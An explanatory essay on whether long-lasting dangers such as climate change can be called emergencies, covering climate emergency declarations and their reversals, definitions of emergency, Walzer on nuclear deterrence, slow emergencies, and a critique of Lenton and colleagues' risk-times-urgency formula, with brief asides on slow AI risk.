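# Can a problem that lasts for decades be called an emergency?

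## What is meant by an emergency, and why is the word disputed for climate change?

An emergency, in the ordinary sense, is a situation of grave danger in which people have to act promptly to avert or limit the harm, such as a house fire or a heart attack. Since 2016, and especially since 2019, parliaments, city councils and scientists have used the word for climate change, a danger that has been building since the nineteenth century and will continue for generations whatever anyone does this year. Some people think this usage is clearly correct, while others think it is confused or harmful. A few of the councils that adopted it have since withdrawn it.

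The word is disputed partly because definitions differ on what an emergency requires besides danger and urgency. Massie (2020), in *Is it a climate 'emergency'?*, an article for a British local-government website, compares two definitions. The Collins dictionary describes an emergency as unexpected and sudden. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the British law on emergencies, requires only (in Massie's paraphrase) that an event or situation threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment somewhere in the United Kingdom. Climate change easily meets the legal definition but fits the dictionary one poorly, so definitions alone can't settle whether an emergency must also be sudden or short.

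An emergency differs from a crisis, a disaster and a chronic condition. A crisis, in the narrow sense, is a turning point after which things settle for better or worse. The political theorist Maloy (2024), in *Beyond Crisis and Emergency*, places a crisis near the end of a danger and an emergency near the beginning. A disaster is harm that has already happened, often because nobody dealt with an emergency in time. A chronic condition, such as diabetes, is a lasting problem that people manage without expecting it to end soon.

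### Three things people do with the word

Someone who calls a situation an emergency may be describing it as a grave danger that leaves little time to act. They may also be claiming money, priority, or permission to break a rule in order to deal with it. In law, the claim can extend to emergency powers, which are legal authority to act outside ordinary procedures or limits while the emergency is in force. The speaker may also be trying to get people, including themselves, to make an unusual effort and put other things aside.

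Suppose a pipe bursts in an upstairs flat at two in the morning. This is an emergency because water is coming through the ceiling and every hour of delay adds to the damage. Calling it an emergency also justifies the tenant in waking the landlord, letting herself into a neighbour's kitchen to reach the stopcock, and asking a plumber to come to her before the customers who booked last week. Half the building is carrying buckets, which nobody would put up with on an ordinary night.

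On such a night, these uses start and stop together, so there is no need to tell them apart. Once the plumber has closed the leak, the danger is over, the neighbour gets her key back and everyone goes to bed. Closing the leak is an exit condition, a requirement that ends the emergency once people meet it.

The same holds when a city's water main bursts. Calgary, in Canada, declared local states of emergency over breaks in its Bearspaw water main and over a flood in 2013, and later lifted each one. Mayor Jeromy Farkas cited both examples in May 2026 when he argued for ending the city's climate emergency too, according to LiveWire Calgary's *Climate emergency declaration rescinded in Calgary* (2026).

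If the water mains under a whole district were failing and would take thirty years to replace, it might still be right to call this an emergency, because the damage would be serious and each year of delay would flood more homes. But no neighbour would leave her kitchen unlocked for thirty years, and nobody could carry buckets for that long. In a long emergency, meaning one that lasts or is likely to last for decades, a person can accept the description but refuse the emergency powers, or accept both and still keep to normal routines. Critics tend to say "permanent emergency" instead, a term that already contains much of their argument.

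Massie thinks it quite easy to argue that climate change is an emergency under Britain's 2004 Act. But most of the powers the Act gives central government involve suspending the normal legislative process so that ministers can make law quickly, and he doubts that the government needs them for climate change. He thinks action is urgent, but perhaps not so urgent that it has to bypass normal channels and proper scrutiny.

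### How "climate emergency" spread

For most of its history as a political issue, climate change was not called an emergency. *Risk? Crisis? Emergency?* (Holmes McHugh, Lemos and Morrison, 2021), a review of research on how such labels affect government, describes "climate risk" as the dominant frame until very recently, and a risk lies in the future. "Climate crisis" became popular between 2006 and 2008, according to one analysis that Maloy cites. "Climate emergency" appeared in a 2014 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

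Two years later, in May 2016, the campaign Climate Emergency Declaration launched a petition asking every Australian parliament and local council to declare a climate emergency. The petitioners argued that wartime mobilisations had proved how quickly nations can restructure their economies under extreme threat, and they called for a similar transformation to zero emissions. Darebin, an Australian municipality, made the first declaration that year.

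A climate emergency declaration is a formal statement by a parliament, government or council that climate change is an emergency. It usually confers no emergency powers. Such declarations were local for two years before spreading to the national level in the spring of 2019. Scotland's First Minister declared a climate emergency on 28 April, and Wales followed a day later. On 1 May the House of Commons approved a climate emergency motion from Jeremy Corbyn, then the Labour opposition leader.

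MPs used the word in different ways in the Commons debate. Corbyn used it to mobilise people. According to Hansard's official record, *Environment and Climate Change* (2019), he said the point of declaring an emergency was to "focus the attention of all of us on the sheer urgency of the issue". The motion itself gave ministers no new powers. In it, MPs cited the finding that, to keep warming to 1.5°C, the world would have to cut emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. They asked the government to aim for net zero before 2050 and to bring proposals for restoring the natural environment within six months. The declared emergency therefore came with deadlines of six months, eleven years and about three decades.

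The BBC's *UK Parliament declares climate change emergency* (2019) reported that Michael Gove, the Environment Secretary, acknowledged a climate "emergency" but did not back Labour's demand to declare one. His position was consistent, since agreeing that there is an emergency does not commit anyone to a particular way of announcing it, though one can also call it evasive. Labour's motion passed without a vote and did not legally compel the government to act.

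Ireland, Canada, Argentina and others declared climate emergencies within a few months. In November 2019, *World Scientists' Warning of a Climate Emergency*, by the ecologists Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2019), declared "clearly and unequivocally" that the planet faces one. The article had 11,258 signatories from 153 countries. The Alliance of World Scientists, through which scientists can still sign, now counts 15,831 from 167 countries. The article opens by recalling that scientists from 50 nations met in Geneva in 1979 and agreed that action was urgently needed, and that similar alarms followed in 1992, 1997 and 2015. It concludes that the situation is now worse, because emissions kept rising through all those alarms. A sceptic will ask how a problem that was already called urgent forty years earlier can be an emergency.

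Later that month, a few days before a United Nations climate summit, the European Parliament voted for a declaration by 429 to 225, with 19 abstentions. Even friendly coverage, such as the World Economic Forum's *European Parliament declares symbolic 'climate emergency' ahead of summit* (2019), called the vote symbolic. Oxford Dictionaries chose "climate emergency" as its Word of the Year for 2019 after use of the term rose by 10,796 per cent in twelve months. Its definition, which Holmes McHugh and colleagues quote, covers any situation that requires urgent action to reduce or halt climate change and avoid potentially irreversible damage. The definition does not require the situation to start suddenly or to have an expected end.

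By May 2020 there were 1,488 climate emergency declarations in 30 countries. Climate Emergency Declaration now counts 2,366 jurisdictions in 40 countries, including over 600 in the United Kingdom and 635 in Canada, with a combined population of more than a billion. These figures come from a campaign, and what they count is not clearly defined. The campaign says it lists only binding motions, but its overview of recent reversals, *UK: Political party ‘declares war’ on climate emergency declarations* (2025), describes the declarations as typically non-binding. Quartz's *Climate emergency declarations cover 14 percent of the world population* points out that the governments on the list do not share a definition of a climate emergency. The total is therefore a fair measure of how widely the phrase has spread, but it is a poor guide to what governments committed to do.

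The number of declarations grew more slowly after 2020, and some councils later revoked theirs. Port Macquarie-Hastings in New South Wales declared an emergency in March 2021 and revoked it eleven months later by 7 votes to 2. It kept its climate programme and only removed the word "emergency" from the policy's title. Durham, in the north of England, became the first British council to rescind its declaration, in July 2025, after the right-wing party Reform UK won control of the council. Three Reform-led councils had rescinded theirs by March 2026, according to the Grantham Research Institute's *7 out of 9 Reform-led councils have scrapped climate targets* (2026). Newcastle-under-Lyme has voted to rescind its declaration, and the council expects to save £6.2 million by cancelling a plan to buy electric waste-collection vehicles, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Reform-run council scraps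 Net Zero target and climate emergency declaration*.

Most of the councillors who wanted to rescind the declarations talked about money rather than the meaning of "emergency", and some doubted that humans are warming the climate at all. Durham's new majority was willing to call a long-term problem an emergency, and immediately declared one for social care. It wanted to give a different cause the priority that the word confers.

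Calgary is the exception, and the most relevant case here, because two members of its council objected to the concept of an emergency itself. In May 2026 the council voted 10 to 5 to rescind its 2021 declaration. Cost had long been disputed there too, but Andre Chabot, who helped bring the motion, argued that "emergency" implies the city will do everything in its power to eliminate the cause, which no city can do with climate change. Farkas said he did not think it prudent "to exist in a permanent state of emergency", but added that he took the environment seriously and that practical work would continue.

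### What the critics claim

Farkas's remark is a short form of a charge that scholars have made at greater length, and it contains three separate claims.

One objection is that emergencies are acute and temporary, so declaring one for decades is a contradiction. Maloy calls "long emergency" an oxymoron, though he allows that people may use the phrase because the problem is hard to name. Massie grants that climate change emerged gradually and that some remedies will take a decade or more, but he still thinks the word is justified because "we have limited time to act".

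According to a summary by Holmes McHugh and colleagues, some critics, including the geographer Mike Hulme, also fear that calling climate change an emergency invites a state of exception, in which a government suspends ordinary law or rights in the name of the emergency. They fear that aims such as reducing poverty would then be neglected. Stacey's study of Canadian declarations, *The Public Law Paradoxes of Climate Emergency Declarations* (2022), describes their legal status as ambiguous, between emergency measure and political rhetoric.

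The remaining claim is that the phrase wears people out, because alarm is meant for short use and people who hear it every year will either become exhausted or stop listening. Holmes McHugh and colleagues ask whether the emergency frame will lose its force if governments keep missing the urgent targets they set, and they list "apocalypse fatigue" among the questions research had not yet answered.

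Critics often treat these objections as one, but each concerns a different use of the word. The possible contradiction is in describing a problem that lasts for decades as an emergency, the fear for democracy is about the powers and priority the word may justify, and the fear of exhaustion is about the effort it demands. A defender could be right about the word's meaning and still be wrong about fatigue. Some of the criticisms are also hard to reconcile. Farkas dismissed Calgary's declaration as "performative", and if a declaration changes nothing, it is hard to see how it could also endanger ordinary politics.

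People who work on the risk that artificial intelligence could cause an irreversible catastrophe face the same question, because transformative AI might arrive over decades rather than a few years. (Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.) If it does take decades, they too would have to decide whether "emergency" accurately describes their situation, what an emergency would entitle anyone to do, and how hard they can ask people to work for that long.

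## Must an emergency be sudden and short?

Critics of "climate emergency" often say that an emergency is by definition sudden and short. Maloy reaches a similar conclusion more carefully than most, starting from English dictionaries published over the past sixty years. They define "emergency" as a sudden or unexpected situation that needs an immediate or prompt response. Their definitions of "crisis" since 1963 have centred on the turning point, which in medicine leads to recovery or death. Later dictionaries added a looser sense of "crisis", any time of great difficulty or danger, and people now use the two words interchangeably. Maloy wants the older senses back because people have different things to do near the start of a danger (an emergency) and near its end (a crisis).

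In an emergency, governments have to react and limit the damage, whereas in a crisis they have to choose a direction and work towards something stable. Maloy sees both in the COVID-19 pandemic. When the virus was new, governments responded to an emergency by restricting gatherings to slow its spread and gain time. Later the task was to reach a "new normal" with the help of new treatments and working arrangements, which was more like managing a crisis.

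In his view climate change is neither. It did not begin suddenly, and it moves slowly. Carbon takes at least twenty years to have significant observable effects, so most of the damage people suffer now comes from what earlier generations emitted. By the same token, nobody can "stop the bleeding" by acting quickly today, because the damage will continue for at least another generation whatever anyone does. Nor can anyone see a turning point ahead. The atmosphere, oceans and ice sheets are too complex for people to know where they are in the process, so they can't identify the moment at which a decision would settle things for better or worse. (Maloy's own proposal is to call climate change a "political epic".)

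One reply is that a change such as the melting of the polar ice may have a tipping point, beyond which it speeds up and can't be halted. Maloy answers that even those most alarmed by tipping points disagree about when they would come, with estimates from a decade or two to a century or more. He cites one proposal for "emergency" action that would delay ten metres of sea-level rise from one thousand years from now to ten thousand. Politics happens over months, years or at most generations, and he doubts that anyone can translate a danger on a geological timescale into a political emergency.

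He also concedes that climate change is clearly large enough to count as an emergency in the loose sense, and he does not want to discourage anyone from calling it urgent in general terms. He doesn't think that people who speak of a "long emergency" are necessarily confused, either. His main worry is that people who believe they are in an emergency look for fast, improvised remedies, and he thinks climate change has few good ones.

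### Does it have to start suddenly?

Dictionary definitions are limited evidence that an emergency must be sudden. They mention a sudden start and a need for prompt action as typical features, but don't specify which of these a situation can lack and still be an emergency. Public Seminar's *Is the coronavirus pandemic an emergency?* interprets the reference to time in the standard dictionary definition as the need for swift or immediate action. On that reading, the definition does not limit how slowly the danger may develop.

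Philosophers who write about emergencies tend to define them in similar ways. Sorell, in *Emergencies and Politics* (2013), defines them as situations, "often unforeseen", that carry a risk of great harm or loss and in which someone must act quickly and decisively to avert or minimise it. The word "often" allows for emergencies that people saw coming. Tanguay-Renaud (2009), in *Making Sense of ‘Public’ Emergencies*, disputes other claims of Sorell's but defines an emergency in almost the same words. Neither definition includes how long an emergency lasts.

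An emergency doesn't have to be a surprise. Suppose hydrologists warn a town on Monday that the river will flood it on Sunday. The town already has an emergency on Monday, despite the forecast, because it will take most of the week to fill sandbags and move the patients out of the hospital, and that work can't wait until the water comes.

Most of the situations that aid agencies and newspapers call emergencies are not sudden either. In *A World of Emergencies*, the sociologist Calhoun (2004) cites one organisation's list of 25 pressing humanitarian emergencies, of which 23 were connected with armed conflict. Wars and the famines that accompany them have causes that go back years. Calhoun objects that the word "emergency" makes such events look sudden, unpredictable and brief when they are usually gradual, predictable and enduring. He compares this to thinking of a body as healthy except for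 an occasional unexpected stroke, when the plaque that causes the stroke has been building up for a long time. He also notes that people still called the Israeli-Palestinian conflict an emergency after half a century.

Calhoun agrees with Maloy that a crisis implies a turning point. He thinks an emergency implies urgency, but nothing about how or when it will end. That helps defenders of the term "climate emergency", because it allows for an emergency that lasts a long time. But Calhoun is also critical of the word, and his evidence is a problem for them. If he is right, people who hear "emergency" will picture something abrupt and short even when the facts are otherwise, and a council that declares one should expect some residents to ask, a few years later, why it isn't over.

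Maloy's remaining point is that nobody can stop the damage. No one can halt climate damage this decade, but on his own account the usual task in an emergency is to limit damage, and people can do that without stopping it. A crew that faces a large forest fire may have no hope of putting it out for weeks. If they can save the town by cutting a firebreak tonight, they have an emergency tonight. Maloy is right that improvised action would do little for climate change, because replacing power stations and boilers takes years of planning. People may still need to start that work soon, and the time it takes is no reason to delay.

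### The danger, the harm and the chance to act

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three lengths of time: how long the danger lasts, how long until the harm arrives, and how long people still have to prevent it. In a house fire all three are short, so there is no need to distinguish them, but in other cases they can be very different.

Suppose a scan shows that a woman has a tumour that will kill her in ten years unless it is removed. She will feel well for most of that time. Surgeons can remove the tumour this month, but after that it will have grown around an artery and become inoperable. The hospital would be right to move her to the front of the queue, and she would be right to cancel her holiday. It would be very strange to say that this is not an emergency because she has ten years to live, when surgeons have only a month to act.

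If only the last of these lengths changed, and surgeons could remove the same tumour at any time in the next nine years, she would face the same danger and the same date of death, but she could sensibly go on holiday first. If the original month passes without an operation, she will still die in ten years and her situation is worse than before, but there is no longer a reason to rush. The month is an emergency because the chance to act is about to end, however far off the harm is and however long the tumour had been growing before anyone found it.

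The woman's case shows that an emergency need not be sudden and that a distant harm can be one. It gives less support to the idea of a long emergency, because her emergency lasts only a month even though her danger lasts ten years. After the operation she goes home, and other patients move up the queue again. For an emergency to last for decades, the chance to act would have to keep shrinking gradually over that whole time.

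Each year of emissions adds to climate change, whose effects on the oceans and ice sheets will last for centuries or longer, so each year people lose the chance to prevent some of the harm. Maloy quotes the NASA scientist Kate Marvel, who says that climate change "isn't a cliff we fall off, but a slope we slide down". He takes this as a sign that the problem is too slow to be an emergency. But someone sliding down a slope, unlike someone who has already gone over a cliff, always has a reason to stop as soon as possible.

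The sea-level example has a similar weakness. The water will arrive on a geological timescale, in one thousand years or in ten thousand, but people would have to act now, within ordinary political time, to make the difference. Maloy's argument about uncertainty is stronger. If experts can't say to within several decades when a tipping point will come, they can't say how long the chance to avoid it will last either. How urgent this makes the problem depends partly on how long an effective response takes. That is easy to miss in the tumour example because an operation takes an afternoon.

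### The argument from contrast

The best argument against long emergencies rests on what an emergency justifies rather than on dictionary definitions. In an emergency, people can justify setting ordinary goods aside, such as by breaking appointments, skipping consultations, putting other causes on hold and going without sleep, because they are departing from their normal life and expect to return to it. If they do this for thirty years, it becomes their normal life, and people born after the emergency began will have known nothing else.

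As an emergency goes on, more of what people give up is also lost for good. A child who misses a month of school because of a flood can catch up by the summer, but a child who misses ten years has lost an education. A fairly modest danger can justify the sacrifices of a short emergency because most of what people give up is only postponed. After a few decades very little of it can be made up later, so the danger would have to be much greater to justify the same sacrifice, and "it's an emergency" is no longer enough of a reason by itself.

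Many accounts of emergencies take this contrast for granted. Fatovic (2014), in *Emergency*, an encyclopedia entry on the concept in political thought, says there is no precise definition but begins by calling an emergency an "extraordinary" occurrence or state of affairs. The political theorist Rubenstein (2015), in *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action*, argues that an audience will accept a claim of emergency only if the person making it cites a historical benchmark that shows how present conditions differ from past ones. She also searched a large collection of English books and found that, over the last few decades, writers have used "permanent crisis" and "chronic crisis" more than "permanent emergency" and "chronic emergency", even after allowing for "crisis" being the more common word. This is only a count of phrases, but it suggests that English speakers find a permanent emergency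 harder to picture than a permanent crisis. Maloy's definitions would lead one to expect the opposite, since they require a crisis, but not an emergency, to end soon.

One possible exception to Rubenstein's rule is the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford's remark in 2000 that the world is in "a constant emergency situation" and that this is why morality demands so much of us. Most people believe that they should drop everything to save a drowning child, and that they may then get on with their own lives. If the emergency is constant, they would never be free to do so. Rubenstein considers Ashford's claim far more dangerous and less beneficial than Ashford suggests.

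### Nuclear deterrence as a permanent emergency

The argument from contrast can be tested on a real case. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political theorist Walzer (1977) defends a "supreme emergency" exception to the rule against killing civilians in war. As Lund (2011) summarises it in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, a nation fighting a just war may be permitted to attack enemy civilians indiscriminately if this is genuinely necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. Walzer discusses Britain's decision to bomb German cities in the Second World War as a possible example. The exception sounds as though it could apply only briefly, while defeat is close.

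Walzer then applies the idea of supreme emergency to nuclear deterrence, in which a government tries to prevent a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker's cities in return. He thinks the threat is immoral, because the government intends to carry it out under certain circumstances and keeps thousands of trained people ready to do so. But a country has no other defence against an enemy that is willing to use the bomb, and any country that can make the threat probably will. The danger of total destruction has existed since 1945, and Walzer writes that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition."

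Walzer also considers how people put up with nuclear deterrence. The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey had compared it to preventing road accidents by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Walzer replies that no one has ever proposed that, whereas governments adopted deterrence with virtually no opposition. The babies would be traumatised for life, but people under a nuclear threat are hostages who "lead normal lives", and most of them never notice it. In his view the strategy works because it is easy. If it had been more painful, he suggests, people might have found another way to avoid nuclear war, or failed to avoid it.

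This is what we would expect if the argument from contrast is right. Outside an emergency, hardly anyone would accept a standing plan to kill millions of civilians. Once the emergency had no end, people got used to the plan. They went to work and raised families under it, and stopped treating it as an exception that somebody had to keep justifying.

Walzer calls supreme emergency permanent, but nine pages later he writes that it is "never a stable position". He says that people who rely on it are obliged to seize any opportunity to escape, and even to take risks to get one. The political philosopher Shue (2004) quotes both passages in *Liberalism*, a chapter on whether liberals can justify weapons of mass destruction. Shue agrees with Walzer that people should take risks to change what is necessary, but objects to his settling, however reluctantly, for coping with an emergency that is "supposedly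 permanent".

The two passages don't strictly contradict each other. A situation can have no end in sight and still be one that people are obliged to try to end. But Shue has found a real weakness, because an appeal to necessity holds only while there is no alternative, and people who have settled into coping are unlikely to look very hard for one. Sorell makes the related point that an emergency excuses less wrongdoing by an individual who negligently allowed it to develop. One could extend this to governments. A government that has ignored possible ways out for forty years has a worse excuse in the fortieth year than in the first, even if the danger is the same size.

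During the Cold War, the Catholic bishops of the United States accepted nuclear deterrence only conditionally. Sagan's *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* quotes their description of it as a "transitional strategy" and a step towards progressive disarmament. On paper, at least, this made deterrence a temporary exception. Several governments still rely on it today, so either the transition is still under way decades later or they have ignored the condition.

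The nuclear case is a strong argument against a permanent permission to do what is normally wrong, but a much weaker one against calling a permanent danger an emergency. *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, a later discussion of the same dilemmas, remarks that a person may reject mutual assured destruction as a policy and still have to live with it as a fact. People who decide that the threats are unforgivable will still have missiles pointed at them.

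Sorell makes the same distinction in discussing Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher. Hobbes thought that people are warlike by nature and therefore always need a government with unlimited power, which amounts to a permanent emergency with permanent emergency powers. Sorell rejects this on factual grounds, arguing that most disagreements between citizens are not about to turn into war. He does not say that "permanent emergency" is a contradiction, so if Hobbes had been right about human nature, Sorell would have needed a different argument against him. Sorell also writes of an "evolving" climate change emergency, though he thinks dictatorship is needed only temporarily, if at all.

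A defender of "climate emergency" can therefore accept the argument from contrast but apply it only to what people set aside. People can do much of what a long danger requires without setting anything aside. Sorell describes how societies "domesticate" familiar emergencies by developing routines for them, such as fire drills and ambulance services. A person whose kidneys have failed needs dialysis several times a week, possibly for decades, and would die without it. But she and the hospital have a timetable, and she can keep her job.

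A critic will answer that this concedes the point, since nobody calls a fire service or a dialysis timetable an emergency. Individual fires are emergencies, but the permanent risk of fire is not. That is a fair objection to using the word for every serious risk. It may not apply to climate change, because a routine has to be adequate to keep a risk from becoming an emergency. If the dialysis machine broke down and the hospital could provide only half the sessions its patients needed, they would have an emergency until someone fixed the machine, however long that took. Ripple and colleagues complained in 2019 that emissions had kept rising through forty years of warnings, which suggests that the existing routines were falling well short.

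### When the danger is already normal

Another difficulty with the argument from contrast is that it depends on whose normal conditions people use as the comparison. If an emergency has to depart from them, people whose normal conditions are terrible can never have one.

Anderson, Grove and colleagues begin *Slow emergencies* (2020) with Maralinga in South Australia, the homeland of the Pitjantjatjara Anangu people, where Britain and Australia carried out atomic tests in the 1950s and 1960s. The tests killed some people at once and others later. The survivors and their families have since lived with high cancer rates, the loss of their land, and uncertainty about whether the radiation will affect their children. The geographers who met them in 2016 found that the usual idea of an emergency, as a single event followed by an immediate response, was "starkly inadequate". Most of the harm came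 over the sixty years after the explosions, to people whom officials found easy to overlook.

The article defines such situations by four features: they kill by wearing people down, they are hard to perceive, they close off people's chances of living differently, and somebody claims they are an emergency. The last feature is deliberate, because much of the article is about the struggle over whether officials will recognise the claim. In *The uneven distribution of futurity*, Grove, Rickards and colleagues later listed racism, poverty, biodiversity loss and climate change as slow emergencies. The breadth of this list is a weakness, because if most of the world's serious injustices are emergencies, the word can't help anyone decide which to deal with first.

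Rubenstein suggests that scholars pay less attention to emergencies and more to emergency claims, which they can study without first settling what an emergency is. In an emergency claim, particular people tell a particular audience that a situation is an emergency, and the audience accepts, ignores or rejects the claim. One can judge a claim by whether the speaker respects democratic standards, which rule out coercion and manipulation but allow appeals to fear or pity. One can also ask who gains when audiences accept such claims, and Rubenstein thinks the answer is often discouraging. Weak groups use emergency claims to get help, but powerful groups use them too. Because audiences look for a change from some earlier state, they tend to favour the victims of a new misfortune over people who have been badly off for years.

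She mentions the argument over gun violence in Chicago. After a bloody Fourth of July weekend in 2014, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the violence an "emergency state", although it was hardly new. He complained in his statement that the city had no plan for reconstruction. The columnist Roland Martin wanted the National Guard sent in. Both wanted people to treat a long-standing problem as urgent, but they had very different remedies in mind.

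Anderson and colleagues know how this can go wrong. In 2007 the Australian government declared an emergency over the safety of children in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory, north of Maralinga, and used the military to occupy 73 of them. They call the continuing effects of that intervention "chilling", but they still call for reclaiming the word "emergency". This seems reasonable up to a point. A family at Maralinga should not have to prove that its troubles are recent before anyone treats them as pressing. But calling a problem an emergency doesn't settle whether a government should send doctors or soldiers, so people who hear such a claim should ask what the speaker wants them to set aside, and for how long.

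## Can a slow danger be urgent?

A danger can take decades to arrive and still leave people no time to spare, if preventing it also takes decades. Defenders of the phrase "climate emergency" often make this point, and in 2019 seven climate scientists turned it into a formula. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, a comment article in the journal *Nature*, define an emergency (E) as risk (R) multiplied by urgency (U):

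E = R × U = p × D × τ / T

"Climate tipping points — too risky to bet against" defines an emergency as a situation in which risk and urgency are both high. Risk is the probability of a bad outcome (p) multiplied by the damage it would do (D), a definition taken from insurers. Urgency is the time people need to respond effectively to an alert (the reaction time, τ or tau) divided by the time they have left to avoid the outcome (the intervention time, T). If τ/T is greater than 1, the response takes longer than the time that remains, and "we have lost control".

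Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, the co-author who devised the formula, explained it using the Titanic in Air Mail's *When is an emergency really an emergency?* (2019). An iceberg ahead becomes an emergency when the captain realises that he might not have enough time to steer a safe course. A large ship turns slowly, so this can happen while the iceberg is still too far away to be an emergency for a rowing boat. Once it is too late to turn, the captain can only move the passengers into any available lifeboats.

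Lenton and his co-authors applied the formula to the climate thresholds known as tipping points. They estimated that the world would need at least 30 years to reach net zero emissions, while the time left to prevent tipping "could already have shrunk towards zero". They concluded that people might already have lost control of whether tipping happens.

Schellnhuber gave milder figures for a different outcome, 2°C of warming. He put the intervention time at 30 years at best and the reaction time at 20 years or more, which makes U at least 0.67. With the 30-year reaction time from his own article, U would have been 1. The urgency of climate change therefore depends on which outcome people want to avoid and on estimates of reaction time, which differed by a decade among co-authors speaking within days of each other.

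### Why the length of time cancels out

U is one length of time divided by another, so it is the same whether people measure both in minutes or in decades. The table uses invented numbers as an illustration.

| Invented case | τ | T | U | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | 8 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.80 | 2 minutes |
| Climate threshold | 30 years | 35 years | 0.86 | 5 years |
| Asteroid, 50 years away | 10 years | 50 years | 0.20 | 40 years |
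| The same asteroid, 40 years later | 10 years | 10 years | 1.00 | None |

The climate threshold is slightly more urgent than the fire, although everything about it takes nearly two million times longer. The same would be true of any other slow danger, including one from AI, if its remedy were equally slow.

In the asteroid example, U rises only because people wait. It takes thirty years to go from 0.2 to 0.5, then doubles to 1 in the next ten. No sudden event turns the asteroid into an emergency, and a government could reasonably feel relaxed about it for most of those forty years.

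U depends heavily on what people count as the reaction. The woman with the tumour in the earlier example had a month in which surgeons could operate. If the reaction time is only the afternoon the operation takes, U is below 0.01 and she could wait for weeks before acting. But if the hospital needs three weeks to arrange scans, a surgeon and an operating theatre, U is about 0.7 and she has only about a week to spare. The reaction time for climate change likewise has to include the time it takes to train electricians and build power lines, as well as the day the last coal plant closes.

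The ratio shows how far each response can fall behind schedule relative to its planned length, which can't be seen from the spare time alone (five years for the programme and two minutes for the fire). If both responses took 20 per cent longer than planned, the firefighters would arrive in 9.6 minutes and save the house, whereas the thirty-year programme would take 36 years and miss the threshold. Still, the difference in spare time matters a great deal for what the urgency justifies, because people can do things in five years that they can't do in two minutes.

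### Where the formula goes wrong

Lenton and colleagues say that risk and urgency must both be high, but not how high, so everyone is free to choose their own cut-off. Their equation also multiplies the two, which allows a high value of one to make up for a low value of the other. Suppose a house worth £300,000 has a 90 per cent chance of burning down and the fire has an urgency of 0.8. Then E is £216,000. Suppose also that the asteroid, still fifty years away, has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth and would do £100 trillion of damage. Its urgency is only 0.2, but its E is £200 billion, which makes it nearly a million times more of an emergency than a house on fire. Few people would use the word that way, so the verbal rule is better than the equation here.

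The probability and the damage are also hard to estimate for tipping points. Some scientists regard a global cascade, in which one tipping point sets off others, as highly speculative. Martin Siegert of Imperial College London, who was not one of the seven, called their work valuable and "a little speculative, but maybe you need to be", according to Common Dreams (2019). The seven argue that a serious risk assessment has to consider such a large and irreversible outcome even if it is poorly understood. That is a good reason not to set p at zero, but it doesn't give a value for p. They also write in the article that no amount of cost–benefit analysis will help with an existential threat, which seems inconsistent with a formula that starts by multiplying probability by damage.

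The formula works worst when little time is left. With a reaction time of 30 years, U is 10 when three years remain, 360 when one month remains, and undefined at zero. But if people can't shorten the reaction time, it is too late to prevent the outcome in all of these cases, so the urgency of prevention ought to disappear instead of growing without limit. A captain who is about to hit the iceberg should stop trying to steer away and instead compare how long it takes to fill the lifeboats with how long the ship will stay afloat.

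The formula treats the reaction time, τ, as fixed, but people can often shorten it. The estimate of "thirty years at best" assumes some level of effort. Solar panels have become a quarter cheaper with each doubling of installed capacity, so each round of building makes the next one easier. If the world would take 45 years to respond at its ordinary pace and 30 years if it hurried, and the threshold were 35 years away, U would be 1.29 at the ordinary pace and 0.86 at the faster one. The case for hurrying is strongest here, because it would make the difference between failure and success, but the formula can't show this because it takes only one value of τ. Someone who used the faster pace would even calculate a lower urgency because people were already treating the problem as urgent.

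The intervention time can change too. In 2019 Lenton and colleagues put the remaining budget for a 50:50 chance of staying within 1.5°C at about 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world was emitting more than 40 billion tonnes a year, so the budget would have lasted about twelve years. Emissions from thawing permafrost and dying forests could use up 300 billion tonnes of it, which would have left about five years. Cutting emissions takes time but also extends the time left. Halving them would have doubled either figure.

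Finally, the formula assumes a single deadline. Will Steffen, another of the co-authors, told the same interviewer as Schellnhuber that there is "a range of these intervention times". He thought people might have 20 to 25 years before the loss of the Greenland ice sheet became unavoidable, and much less time for coral reefs. Other harm has no deadline and is more like the slope Kate Marvel described. Stefan (2019) writes in *How much CO2 your country can still emit, in three simple steps* that the warming reached before temperatures stabilise depends, to a good approximation, on all the carbon dioxide humanity has ever emitted. A single date is easier to campaign on, but it creates problems when it passes.

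### How much time is left?

Lenton and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They call it a "saving grace" that people may still have some control over how fast the damage builds up after a threshold is crossed. The ten metres of sea-level rise mentioned earlier may already be unavoidable, but it could take about ten times as long at 1.5°C of warming as it would above 2°C. So "lost control" means that people can no longer choose whether the ice melts, though they can still affect how fast. This is a good reply, but it departs from the formula, because a rate of damage has no intervention time.

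More recent evidence makes a single value of T even harder to defend. *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025) reported that the world had warmed by about 1.4°C and would pass 1.5°C within a few years. Permafrost on land, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, and an ocean circulation south of Greenland probably have tipping points at around 1.5°C. Mountain glaciers, northern forests and the larger system of Atlantic currents that carries heat northwards probably have theirs at around 2°C. The report describes the window for preventing some of these changes as "rapidly closing" and calls for the world to halve greenhouse gas emissions from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050.

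Warm-water coral reefs are the clearest case of a system that has probably already passed its threshold. The central estimate of their tipping point is 1.2°C of warming, and they are dying on an unprecedented scale. Science News' *Coral collapse signals Earth's first climate tipping point* (2025) reports that they are virtually certain to pass a point of no return even if warming never exceeds 1.5°C. For most reefs, there may be no time left to avoid the tipping point. People could still save small refuges by reducing overfishing and pollution, and the editors think that reducing warming towards 1°C could prevent the permanent loss of the reefs.

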